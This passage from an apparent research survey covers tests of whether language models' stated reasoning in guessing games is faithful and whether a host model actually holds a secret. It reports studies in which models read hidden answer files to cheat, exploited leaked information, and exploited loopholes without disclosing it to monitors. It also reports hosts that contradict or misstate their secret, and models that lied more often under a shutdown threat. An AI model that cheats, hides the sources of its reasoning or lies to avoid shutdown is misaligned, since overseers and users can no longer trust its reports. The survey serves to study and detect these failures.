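The multiple-choice results suggest that a model can pick the right code without deducing it. In the standard game, Phi-4 picked the right code over randomly generated ones 67% of the time, although it could hardly ever work the code out from a log. Most models scored higher on bigger games, the opposite of what one would expect from deduction. Golde and colleagues attribute this to statistical regularities learned in training. Late guesses in a well-played game may also resemble the secret, so a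 model that prefers the option most like the prompt will often be right. Phi-4's score did drop to 61% when the wrong options differed from the code by only one peg. In a game where the model writes out its reasoning, it could choose a guess by resemblance and present it as a deduction.

MastermindEval scores only the codes, but its prompt includes an instruction to analyse all the feedback step by step before each guess, so the transcripts contain reasoning that a claim checker could use. Testing current models would require a larger game, because o3-mini already solved nearly all the finished logs in early 2025. However, it won only 60% of whole games with six positions and eight colours, and 29% with seven positions and nine colours.

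### ABBEL: guessing from a written belief

In an ordinary game, the guesser sees the whole log and can ignore its own written conclusions. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) removes the log and splits each turn into two stages. First, the model receives the rules, its previous written belief, its last guess and the reply to that guess, and writes an updated belief. Then it receives only the rules and the updated belief, and chooses its next guess, so anything it learned on earlier turns can affect the guess only through that text. In Wordle, a belief might record the excluded letters and that A is third and R is fourth.

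The researchers compared this set-up with two others. In both, the model had the full history, but it wrote a belief in only one. They used six tasks, including Wordle, Twenty Questions and a Mastermind game with four-digit codes, with 40 games or cases each. In most tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at least as often from its belief alone as with the full history, though its success rate dropped slightly in Mastermind. The success rates of DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 usually fell more, except in Twenty Questions.

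R1 reasoned directly from the belief when it had nothing else, but when it also had the history, it tended to ignore the belief and work everything out again. In one Wordle game, the belief already gave the pattern S, blank, A, R, T. R1 still went back through its earlier guesses, had trouble placing the T, and arrived at the same pattern. A checker would have passed the written belief as correct, although the model barely used it.

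Taking away the history also let mistakes persist, and the researchers found many in Wordle and Mastermind. Some came from bad reasoning, such as assuming that a code couldn't repeat a digit. Others came from false statements about earlier play. In one Mastermind game the secret was 4518, and R1's belief was that the code began with 45, followed by one of 1, 2 or 3 and one of 7 or 8, in either order. That allows twelve codes. R1 guessed 4517, and the feedback was that three digits were in place and none were misplaced. Three of the twelve codes fit: 4518, 4527 and 4537. But R1 cited feedback from an earlier guess that it had never made, concluded that the 7 had to be last, and wrote down only 4527 and 4537, which excluded the secret.

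The new belief is false, and by the labels above it is possible but unwarranted. But if the model then guesses 4527, the belief is probably a faithful account of why, because the model had no other basis for that guess from earlier turns.

Even this design doesn't make the stated reasoning fully faithful. The model still reasons between reading the belief and choosing a guess, and that reasoning may leave things out. As R1's false memory shows, a model can also bring in information that its written belief doesn't contain. The belief can also affect the guess through features other than its meaning, such as the order of the codes it lists.

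Lidayan and colleagues also graded beliefs automatically to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a three-character code game. A program calculated which characters were possible in each position, and a belief earned a point only if it matched exactly. After this training, the model made an average of 9.0 wrong guesses per game, compared with 10.8 after training on results alone and 9.7 for a model trained with the full history. Better beliefs seem to have led to better guesses, which is some evidence that the guesses depended on the beliefs.

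Grading each position separately misses some errors. In the 24-code game, if the remaining candidates are 324 and 142, the first digit can be 1 or 3, and the second and third can each be 2 or 4. A model that also kept 124 and 342, which the first reply rules out, would give the same options for each position. To check whether a model has the right candidates, a tester should compare whole codes.

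The researchers stopped grading a game after the first wrong belief so that they wouldn't penalize the model again for errors that followed from it. Claim checking needs a similar rule. Once R1 had ruled out 4518, "the last digit is 7" followed correctly from what it had written, though not from the log. The tester can label each claim twice, once against the log alone and once against the log plus the model's earlier claims, and compare the labels to find where the reasoning first went wrong.

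### When the guess doesn't fit the reasoning

A false deduction may still be faithful, and one way to check is to run the same position many times. Suppose 324 and 142 are the only codes left, and the model sometimes writes "there is no 1 in the code". If it never guesses 142 in those runs but guesses it about half the time in the others, it is more likely that the false claim led to the guess. To confirm this, the tester would have to edit the claim and see whether the guess changes.

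A guess that is not on the model's own list of candidates is evidence of unfaithfulness or of a slip, unless the model was trying to gather information. Cunanan and Thielscher call a guess useful if different candidates would give different replies to it, and they prove that the best strategies make only useful guesses. So the tester should first check whether the guess would divide the candidates that the model listed, even if that list is wrong.

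Suppose the model writes "only 324 and 142 remain" and then guesses 413. That guess would score two misplaced digits against either code, so it can neither win nor tell them apart. Guessing 243 would tell them apart, but guessing either candidate would do the same and win half the time. A player who believed what the model wrote and wanted to win quickly would therefore guess 324 or 142, not 413 or 243.

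The model may still have made a simple copying mistake. *SymStep* (2026) includes a logic puzzle in which the reasoning establishes that Adam is the engineer and Chris is the teacher, but the final answer swaps the two jobs. That looks like a slip, though nothing in the text proves it.

More runs can help tell the difference. Slips should be scattered, and they should become rarer when the tester gives the model only the list and asks it to choose a code. If the model writes the same two candidates in 50 runs and guesses 413 in 30 of them, stray slips are an unlikely explanation. The tester can then swap two digits throughout the rules and the log. If the model guesses 413 out of habit, it will keep doing so, but if it consistently misapplies the feedback, its guess should change along with the digits.

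It also matters whether guesses that contradict the list are correct. Suppose a model writes R1's mistaken belief that only 4527 and 4537 remain, then correctly guesses 4518. One such guess could be luck, but if a model repeatedly guesses secrets it left off its list, its guesses must depend on something the list doesn't reflect. The list is then not a faithful account of the guesses, whether the model worked out the correct candidates without writing them down or learned the secret some other way.

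### Too many right guesses

Some unfaithful reasoning produces no mismatch. A model that has seen the secret could write "two codes remain, 324 and 142, so I'll try 142", and every claim would pass the check. Only a large number of games can expose this.

If a program draws the secret with equal probability from all the codes and gives exact feedback, each of the n remaining candidates has a probability of 1/n. A guesser that relies only on the log can't expect to be right more often than that, however well it reasons. Over 80 positions with two candidates left, each from a different game, it would average at most 40 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of √(80 × ½ × ½), or about 4.5. A score of 60 is about 4.5 standard deviations above 40, and such a guesser would do that well or better only about four times in a million. If the model scores 60 and its stated reasoning mentions only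 the log, this suggests that it used information the reasoning leaves out.

The size of the excess gives a rough estimate of how often the model used that source. If the source gives the model the right answer in a share q of the positions and the model guesses with even odds in the rest, its hit rate is ½ + q/2. Sixty hits out of 80 is a hit rate of three-quarters, so q is about one-half.

The test is weak when the model rarely uses the other source. At q = 0.1, the expected number of hits is 44, which is within the normal range. The test is more sensitive in positions with more candidates. When six candidates remain, as after the opening guess in the example, 80 guesses should give about 13 hits, with a standard deviation of 3.3. Using the source a tenth of the time would raise the expected number of hits to 20. If the number of candidates, n, varies between positions, the tester can sum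 1/n over all the guesses to get the expected number of hits, and (1/n)(1 − 1/n) to get the variance.

Evaluators first have to rule out more ordinary explanations. If some secrets come up more often than others, a model can guess better by learning which ones. Leaving out lost games also raises the hit rate. Each game should also be a new conversation, because a model that finds a leak in one game may use it in the next, which would keep the results from being independent.

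This kind of excess has already exposed a leak by accident. *CausalGame* (2026), which presents a set of games about cause and effect, says that some agents' reports during development were "suspiciously well informed". A programming interface had revealed the name of the hidden scenario. On trials where agents had the name, survival rates in the game were 9 to 28 percentage points higher, depending on the model. GLM-5.1 went from 66% to 94%. At least one agent described the inference openly in its reasoning, so agents don't always conceal their use of a leak.

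In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave models a simulated file system alongside Wordle and other games, hid the answer in a file the model could read, and had a program record whether it did. Over runs of three games, Grok 4.1 Fast read the hidden file in 56.3% of runs, o3 in 29.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1.8% and GPT-5.4 in none. In a separate experiment with ten consecutive Wordle games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

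These rates count how often the model reads the file, regardless of what it writes about it. A faithfulness test would also check whether the reasoning before the next guess mentions the file. On other tool-use tasks, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes where they exploited a loophole. A monitor reading the reasoning would miss the other 28%.

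A tester could combine these ideas in a hint test where the log supports 324 and 142 equally. The model also has access to a file that names the secret, and the tester runs two copies of the game that differ only in which of the two numbers the file names. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) used this kind of control with fictional characters. It changed only information that a character couldn't have perceived, and many models changed the character's reply to match. In the game, if the guess follows the file in both copies over repeated runs, the file influenced it, and reasoning that presents the guess as a free choice between two candidates has left out that influence.

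The model's reasoning may also reveal a leak. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model that could see the answer stated it within the first fifth of its reasoning 47.4% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a model that couldn't. Since a model often states the answer early without having seen it, one early answer doesn't prove a leak. But over many positions with two candidates left, the tester can count how often the code the model mentions first is the secret. Without outside information, that should also happen about half the time. The count can reveal a leak even if the model then guesses the other code.

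## When the model is the host: testing whether it holds a secret at all

When a tester only asks a model to think of a word and host the game, there may be no secret to check its answers against. Then "my word has no A in it" is neither true nor false, and there is little point in asking whether the host's reasons for saying it are correct. The tester first has to find out whether the host has a commitment, a secret that it fixed before the questions began and that still determines its answers.

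### Why there may be no secret

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, pointed out this problem in Twenty Questions. A human host picks an object and sticks to it, but a chat model can answer without picking one, provided each answer fits the earlier ones. When the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers, so it looks as if it had that object in mind all along. Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating this last reply. The model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, which would not happen if it had chosen one at the start.

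The reason is that a chat model receives the conversation so far as text and computes a probability for each possible next word, and a program then draws one at random. Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, apply this to rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the model has just written that it has made its choice, without naming it. Its activations at that point depend only on the text, so they and the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors are the same in every game with the same text. Chance enters only when the program draws a word, and the model hasn't yet named an option. If the probabilities are spread over the three options, the model hasn't chosen. If they strongly favour rock, they do so every time a conversation reaches this point, which Jahrens and Martinetz regard as a bias or reflex rather than a choice. The argument concerns only hidden choices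 that could differ between two games with the same text, so it is narrower than the paper's title.

The activations that providers often keep in memory to save time can't hold a choice that the model's input doesn't already determine, because, as *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* explains, they are a fixed function of that input. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a model told to choose secretly among ten options spread its answers over all ten, but when the researchers wrote a particular choice into its context, that option received about 99.9% of the probability.

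### A short proof, and what it leaves open

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned the observation into a theorem about any host that sees only the public conversation. For example, suppose the host in the number game from 1 to 8 has said that its number is above 4 and even, so 6 and 8 both fit. The guesser now asks whether the number is 8. The correct answer is yes if the secret is 8 and no if it is 6. The conversation is the same in both cases, so the host says yes with the same probability p. It is right with probability p if the secret is 8, and with probability 1 − p if the secret is 6. These add up to 1, so the host can't be sure of being right in both cases.

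The general proof has the same steps. Let H be the public conversation, and let s and s′ be two secrets that fit it. Some question x, such as "is it s?", requires different replies for the two. The host draws its reply from a distribution π(reply | H, x), which doesn't depend on the secret because the host has access only to H and x. To be right for both secrets, the distribution would have to put all its probability on each of two different replies, which is impossible. The host can avoid this only by revealing enough in public to leave a single candidate, which anyone reading the conversation could then infer.

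The theorem's proof shows only that the host can't be right for every secret it might have chosen. It doesn't rule out a host that sticks to one secret and never contradicts itself. For example, a host that uses the word "planet" in every game of Hangman will answer consistently, and a guesser who doesn't know about the habit still faces many possible words. Strictly speaking, such a host satisfies both of the properties that Baldelli and colleagues say are incompatible.

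When the researchers asked models to reveal their Hangman words, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B favoured "planet" and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B favoured "python", while the Qwen3 models leaned towards "elephant" and "apple". A habitual secret like these is a kind of commitment, because it exists before the questions and determines the answers, but the model didn't choose it for this game. A tester can expose the habit by playing many games and counting how often each secret appears.

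### The fork test

In a fork test, the experimenter copies one conversation into several branches and asks a different question in each. The answers in one branch can't influence those in another, so a host with no secret can't use its first answer to keep the rest consistent.

Baldelli and colleagues applied the test to Hangman, where the host thinks of a word and the player guesses letters, and to a medical exercise in which the host has a condition in mind and the player asks about symptoms. A program acted as the player. After four turns it forked the conversation and, in one branch, asked the host to reveal the secret. It then made a list of five candidates, the revealed secret and four others, that all fitted the answers so far. It asked about each candidate in a separate branch, allowing only yes or no. The host passed if it said yes to the secret it had revealed and no to the other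 four.

The researchers sorted the failures into four types:

- Leakage: the host had already named the secret in the public conversation.
- Over-confirmation: it said yes to the revealed secret and also to at least one other candidate.
- State substitution: it denied the revealed secret but said yes to a different one.
- All denial: it said no to all five.

A host with no secret will sometimes pass by luck. If it answers yes to each candidate independently with probability q, it passes with probability q(1 − q)⁴, which peaks at about 8% when q = 1/5. This peak is a rough baseline for the table, which shows the share of 50 games that each host passed.

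| Model | Hangman: conversation only | Hangman: reasoning kept | Hangman: private notes | Medical: conversation only | Medical: reasoning kept | Medical: private notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2% | 94% | 76% | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% | 82% | 98% | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 94% | 92% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12% | 98% | 100% | 14% | 82% | 56% |

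In the "reasoning kept" columns, the host's context included all its private reasoning from earlier turns. In the "private notes" columns, a separate step rewrote a private note after every reply, and the host's context included that note for the next one. The notes usually stayed under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the kept reasoning. Letting the host decide when to update its notes worked less well, with pass rates in Hangman between 12% and 78%.

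The Hangman scores without private memory are about what luck would produce, and moving the fork to turn 2, 6 or 8 made little difference. GPT-OSS-120B's 26% in the medical game is harder to explain by luck. It often named the same condition, sarcoidosis, so habit may account for some of the passes. Baldelli and colleagues also tested four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve things from the conversation but have no place for a privately chosen secret. None passed more than 14% of Hangman games, and the researchers conclude that these systems do no better than a plain model. But with one of them, Mem0, GPT-OSS-120B passed 50% of the medical games, nearly as many as with its reasoning kept. Habit might also explain this result.

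A model can also fail the test when it does have a secret. Qwen3-32B did badly in the medical game even with private notes, and without them it tended strongly to name its condition in public. A host that does this may have a secret but fail to keep it. Results should therefore include the type of failure as well as the pass rate. For example, GPT-OSS-20B mostly denied every candidate, while GPT-OSS-120B often said yes to several Hangman words.

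If the host has private notes, the tester also has to copy them into every branch, because a branch without them loses the record of the secret the host committed to.

In November 2025 the same researchers tried Hangman on three commercial products: ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three played and answered whether their word contained an A. When the researchers then asked whether the word was written anywhere the model could access, all three said it wasn't. Gemini's interface showed a summary of its reasoning, which gave the chosen word as GALAXY on the first turn. On the second turn the summary gave JUNGLE, and Gemini replied that there was no A.

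Each summary could accurately describe its own turn. If the model settled on JUNGLE in the second turn, then JUNGLE was its reason for saying no. But someone who read only the first summary would have expected a yes, because GALAXY has two As. A host's stated reasoning can therefore be faithful in every turn and still be useless for predicting its later answers.

### Adding up the "yes" answers

A related test asks the host yes-or-no questions instead of asking it to reveal its secret. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. After a reply saying that the model had done so, they asked whether it was a particular number. They asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, using a separate conversation each time.

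Suppose a host picks number i with probability P(i) and answers truthfully. It says yes to "is it i?" exactly when it has picked i, so the probability of a yes is P(i). Added up over all ten questions, the yes probabilities come to

P(1) + P(2) + … + P(10) = 1.

This holds even for a host that picks 7 far more often than 3.

Eleven of the 17 models had a sum of 0.05 or less. They said no to nearly every number, so if they had picked one, at least one of those answers must have been wrong. Reasoning models didn't reach 1 either, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.64 and o3-mini at 0.205. A few models came close to 1, including Llama-3.1-8B at 0.98 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.085.

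A committed, truthful host's yes rates must sum to 1, but a host without a commitment can also have rates that sum to 1. For example, a host that answers each of the ten questions independently and says yes 10% of the time has a sum of 10 × 0.1 = 1. If the tester forks one conversation and asks this host all ten questions, the chance of exactly one yes is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The host denies every number in about 35% of trials and confirms two or more in the remaining 26%. A committed, truthful host confirms exactly one every time. The fork test checks whether the answers within one game are consistent, which the sum can't show because it reflects only how often the host says yes on average.

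GPT-4o's sum of 1.085 looks like a case of this. Huang and colleagues report that it said yes 60.5% of the time for 7, 20% for 6, 12.5% for 8 and 5.5% or less for each of the other numbers. If the model answered independently in each branch of a fork at those rates, exactly one branch would contain a yes in only about 49% of games. The sum also changed with the size of the range, whereas a committed host's sum would be 1 for any range. It was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3, so the model said yes to more than two of the three numbers on average, and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20.

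The results also depend on the "temperature" setting. Lowering it makes the most probable word more likely to be picked at each step. At a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1, GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 89.5% of conversations and hardly ever to anything but 6 or 7. By the same calculation, it would then give exactly one yes in about 82% of forks. The model still wouldn't have chosen a number; its answers would just favor 7 more consistently. Testers should therefore report the temperature and, if they can, run the test at more than one.

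### Waiting for a contradiction

Both of these tests interrupt the game to ask about the secret directly. Huang and colleagues instead kept the game going to see whether the answers would contradict each other. In their game, the host thinks of an object and a program asks for comparisons, such as whether the object is heavier than an elephant or smaller than a car. The program asked up to 250 questions and stopped once no object on the researchers' list fit all the answers.

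GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o answered all 250 questions without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is holding on to an object that isn't written down, but one of their controls casts doubt on this. They named the object for GPT-4o at every step and gave it the correct rankings, so it only had to look up each comparison. It still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. An error in about one of every 200 answers would be enough to cause that over 250 questions.

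A long run of questions therefore tests the host's accuracy as much as its commitment to a secret, and a contradiction doesn't show that there was no secret. To estimate how many contradictions come from plain error, a tester can run the same control and count how often a host contradicts itself when the secret is in its context.

The Twenty Questions task in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) keeps ordinary error down by giving the host a great deal of help. The prompt lists 80 to 100 words and the categories each belongs to, such as "mammal", and the host chooses one of the words. A program asks up to 20 questions about categories before making a final guess. It keeps track of which words remain possible, and the host loses as soon as it does any of the following:

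- says yes to a category that contains only words already ruled out;
- says no to a category that contains every remaining word;
- denies the last remaining word;
- confirms a word already ruled out.

Some of the questions are traps. In 10% of its category questions, the program picks a category that contains only excluded words, and in another 10% it picks one that contains every remaining word.

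Google's Gemini 2.0 models avoided contradictions in most games, from 82.5% for Flash-Lite to 95.5% for Pro. But a host can do this without choosing a word. Before each reply, it can use the list and the log to work out which words remain, then give any answer that leaves at least one. The scores are therefore evidence that the models can keep track of a conversation, but not of whether they had a word in mind.

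### Consistent hosts with nothing to hide

How long a host that hasn't chosen a secret can avoid contradicting itself depends on how well it keeps track of its earlier answers. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* calculated how quickly the possible secrets narrow in Bulls and Cows. The secret is a number with five different digits that doesn't start with 0, which leaves 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possibilities, and the host scores each guess as in Mastermind. A host with a secret only has to compare the guess with it, but a host without one has to find an answer that fits all its earlier ones. An honest host's answers typically leave 3,864 candidates after the first guess, about 54 after the third and one by the fifth.

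The researchers simulated several hosts against a guesser that always picks a random remaining candidate. One host ignored the history and gave answers that were plausible for the current guess alone. It had contradicted itself in 12% of games after two turns, 79% after five and all of them by the seventh. A host that properly accounted for the history on 95% of its turns, and ignored it on the rest, still contradicted itself in 12% of games. When it accounted for the history on only 80% of turns, that rose to 41%. Because one bad answer can make a whole game inconsistent, a host has to be very reliable to appear honest.

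The most interesting host never contradicts itself and never chooses a number. At each turn it picks a random candidate from those that remain, scores the guess against it, and forgets it. A player can't tell this host from an honest one, and a short calculation shows why. Fix the sequence of guesses, and let N₀ be the number of possible secrets at the start and N₁, N₂ and so on the number left after each answer. An honest host gives a particular series of k answers only if its secret is one of the Nₖ numbers that fit them all, so the probability of that series is Nₖ/N₀. The uncommitted host gives each answer with a probability equal to the share of remaining candidates that call for it, so for the whole series the probability is

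(N₁/N₀) × (N₂/N₁) × … × (Nₖ/Nₖ₋₁) = Nₖ/N₀.

The two are equal for every possible series. In the simulation both hosts lasted an average of 5.92 guesses.

A fork test can tell a committed host from an uncommitted one. If ten candidates remain and the tester asks about each in a separate branch, an uncommitted host picks afresh in every branch and says yes with probability 1/10. It therefore gives exactly one yes only 39% of the time, whereas a committed host always does. The uncommitted host would still pass the test of Huang and colleagues, because its yes probabilities add up to 1.

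An uncommitted host can also cheat without contradicting itself, so checking its answers against each other would not catch it. One simulated host always gave the answer that left the most candidates. Games against it took 8.37 guesses on average, 41% more than games against an honest host.

### Five games against ChatGPT Voice

In November 2026 the same researchers played five games of Bulls and Cows against ChatGPT Voice, in Turkish. A web page read each guess aloud and, after every reply, recalculated which numbers were still possible. ChatGPT said at the start of each game that it had picked a number. In all five games its answers eventually ruled out every possible number, at turns 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. Until then they narrowed the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's answers would have.

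A game's first contradiction doesn't prove that the host has no number, because the host could have one and score a guess wrongly. But such a mistake is hard to believe in the fourth game. Only 73685 fit ChatGPT's first six answers, so the page guessed it, and ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place. A host that had 73685 in mind would have had to misjudge a perfect match. When the researchers gave up and asked for the number, ChatGPT named 34785, which contradicted five of its seven answers. In the first game, the number it named contradicted all eight of its answers, and in another game it said that it had forgotten the number.

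The simulated host that best matched these results respected the history on about 30% of its turns, though any rate up to 60% was compatible with them. Five games on one account on one day can't support a more precise estimate. The experimenter typed in the spoken answers by hand, but the transcripts are public, so anyone can check them.

### Sealing the secret

A player can't tell from the answers whether the model has committed to a number, so *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* proposes having a server draw the number at random and store it where the model can't read it. The model calls a program to score each guess and only reports the result. The server also publishes a hash of the secret before the first guess.

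A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, called a hash. The hash is easy to calculate, but with a good function it is practically impossible to recover the text from it or to find a second text that produces the same one. Publishing the hash therefore fixes the number without revealing it. If the server hashed only the number, a player could hash all 27,216 possibilities and see which one matched, so the server first adds a long random string, called a salt. At the end it reveals the number and the salt. The player hashes them again, compares the result with the published hash, and can then rescore every guess against the revealed number. This would expose the host that kept changing its number to prolong the game.

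In a voice conversation, the model would read out only the first eight characters of the hash, with the full hash on screen. A player would need the full hash because eight characters allow only about 4.3 billion combinations, so a dishonest host could try different salts until another number matched them.

A published hash is useless if the model made it up. When the researchers challenged Gemini 3 over its Hangman word, it offered to restart the game and print a hash of the new word. Unless it ran code to calculate the hash, it would very likely have printed characters that matched no word.

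The sealed design guarantees a fair game, but it gives a faithfulness test little to examine, because the model never sees the secret and doesn't work out the answers. A simpler version suits the test better: the tester draws the secret and puts it in a hidden message that the model can read and the player can't. The model might reveal the secret or score a guess wrongly, but the tester can check everything it says about the secret. The tester can also run two copies of the game that differ only in the secret, to see whether the answers differ too.

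### Hosts with somewhere to keep a secret

The theorem applies only to a host that sees nothing beyond the public conversation. In early 2026 that fairly described many reasoning models. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that models such as o3 and o4-mini discard their reasoning after each turn, so a secret word chosen while reasoning would be gone by the next question. But OpenAI now lets developers carry the available reasoning from earlier turns into later ones, for models that support it. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, its programming interface keeps earlier reasoning by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but removes it for older Opus and Sonnet models and for every Haiku model.

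A tool can do the same job by letting the model write its word to a private file at the start and read it before each reply. The model then no longer has to rely only on the public conversation. Shanahan and colleagues had already mentioned a private monologue as a remedy, along with writing the object into the visible conversation in encoded form, which works only as long as the guesser can't decode it.

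None of this guarantees that the model commits to a secret. It still has to write the secret down and then use it. In a long game, software that shortens or summarises old parts of the conversation may also drop the secret. A consumer product may not use the settings a developer can see. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* notes that there is no published information on whether ChatGPT Voice keeps its reasoning between turns.

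A tester therefore has to record what the host could see on each turn, since the same model may pass a fork test with one setting and fail with another. Anthropic lets developers override the default in either direction, so a tester can run the same games with earlier reasoning kept and with it removed. If the host passes only when it keeps its reasoning, the secret was probably in the reasoning. If the tester can read that reasoning in full, they can find the secret the host stated before the questions began, which a host without private memory can't provide. They can then check each later answer against that secret. Answers that repeatedly fit some other word would show that the host had stopped using the one it wrote down.

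## When a false statement about the secret counts as evidence of deception

Suppose a host says early in a game that its number is 3 and later says it is 7. A researcher might conclude that the host changed its mind or lied, but both conclusions assume that the host had a number in the first place. Two studies from March 2026 drew such conclusions, one about drifting beliefs and one about lying.

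### Drifting beliefs

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the host ten numbers or ten named things and told it to choose one secretly. Another model then asked it yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation into a side branch and asked the host for the index, from 0 to 9, of the item it had selected. The main game continued without this exchange, so it couldn't affect later turns.

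The drift rate is the number of times the host's answer to the side question changed, divided by the number of turns.

| Host | Drift rate: numbers | Drift rate: named things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

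The answer changed at least once in almost every game. Luo and colleagues treat the answer as the model's "internal belief state" and conclude that the host's secret goal shifts during the game.

The temperature was 0 wherever the provider allowed it, so changes in the host's answer mostly reflect new text in the conversation rather than chance. But a host with no secret would also change its answers in response to new text. If it names 3 and then says no to "Is it below 5?", it has to name something else next time. A host that picks afresh from the n items still possible will change its answer with probability 1 − 1/n, which is 80% with five items left and 50% with two. The drift rate therefore depends partly on how quickly the questions narrow the list.

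The study's training experiment also casts doubt on the idea that the side question reveals a belief behind the host's answers. When the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its answers to the side question close to its first one, its drift rate fell from 37% to 14%, but a judge model still found contradictions in every game. Training with an ordinary prediction loss left the drift rate at 32% but reduced the share of games with contradictions to 14%. If the side question revealed a secret that determined the host's yes-or-no answers, we'd expect the two measures to improve together.

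### Writing the secret down

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the independent researcher Yakov Shkolnikov criticises this study for what he calls "deferred commitment", the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made it. The side question adds new text, so the answer shows what the model favours after reading the question, not necessarily anything it had settled on before.

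Shkolnikov tested this on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbers and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". A program wrote the "DONE" itself, so the text was identical in every game with the same list. The model's later answers were spread over all ten options, but when the prompt named the secret, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

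With the secret in the prompt, both models also answered correctly in all 160 cases when he asked for the number instead of its index. Repeated questions produced drift like that in Luo and colleagues' study when no secret was written down, and almost none when one was. When he let a model name a choice at random and added that choice to the conversation, its later answers matched the choice in about 99% of branches.

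He also asked the models why they had chosen their option. They explained whatever choice was by then in the conversation, and if the prompt had also supplied a reason, they gave that reason. If a host settles on 8 only when someone asks, its explanation of why it chose 8 at the start can't be faithful, even if it sounds sensible, because it made no such choice then.

The experiment has a weakness as a reply to Luo and colleagues, whose models gave their own answers to the yes-or-no questions. In Shkolnikov's experiment, the program also wrote the host's answers, and in the main version they ruled out every option but one. Those answers would usually have excluded a model's habitual favourite, so the design itself caused some of the drift. Shkolnikov also ran a version whose questions excluded nothing, which is the better comparison with Luo and colleagues' game.

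Both papers report that the shifting stops when the host's context contains its target, though Luo and colleagues give no figures for this. The papers disagree about whether the host's belief changed or it never had one. That difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to accuse the host of lying, though it hardly matters to someone who just wants a host that keeps its secret.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, also asks the model about the same claim three times without pressure. If the answers are inconsistent, it records "no belief" and counts the case separately from lies. By that standard, a host that names 3, then 7, then 1 has no belief about its number to contradict.

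### False answers the model didn't favour

Even a host that has a secret can make a false statement about it by chance. Suppose its context says that the word is "apple", and the player asks "Is it an apple?" If the model gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20%, it will answer "no" one time in five, even though the true answer is more likely. Shkolnikov argues that researchers shouldn't treat such a reply as the model's preference.

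To demonstrate this, he gave the models a twenty-line equipment log and asked questions such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. He measured the probabilities of yes and no before sampling a reply. The sampling settings usually excluded the false answer because it was too improbable, but it remained possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five replies was false. He then let a random selector choose between yes and no, and 53% of the replies were false, although the selector had no access to the correct answer and no incentive to mislead.

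The distinction is clearest for one-word replies. A model that reasons at length randomly samples many tokens before it answers, and each one becomes part of the text it works from. An unlikely sample might lead it to write "I'll deny it", after which it would probably favour the denial. The probabilities for its final answer wouldn't show that chance had played a part.

With a closed model, the tester usually can't see the probabilities but can repeat the question in many fresh branches. A host that denies its word in 10 of 50 branches favours the truth, while one that denies it in 45 favours the falsehood. The second host may still be mistaken about its word.

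### Denying every object

Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, used a fork test to look for lies. The host chose one object from a list of three to five, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and answered a few general questions about it, such as whether it was edible. The researchers then forked the conversation and asked about a different object in each branch. On every turn, the host had to write its selected object, its reasoning and a yes or no. If it said no in every branch, the researchers counted the game as deception.

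The experiment used three versions of the prompt. One contained only the rules, one added that the host would lose if it said yes when the player named its object, and one included a threat to shut the host down if it lost. Each model played 300 games with each version, at a temperature of 0.

| Host | Rules only | Losing defined | Shutdown threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.28% | 26.72% |
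| Qwen-3-235B | 0% | 0.32% | 42.00% |

The 300 games are reorderings of only ten lists, and 120 of them use the same five planets, so they are not fully independent. But under the threat, the rates for Gemini and Qwen rose on all ten lists, so the effect doesn't come from a single category. The size of the effect ranged from 5% (shapes) to 54% (drinks) for Gemini, and from 17% (vehicles and clothing) to 83% (cutlery) for Qwen.

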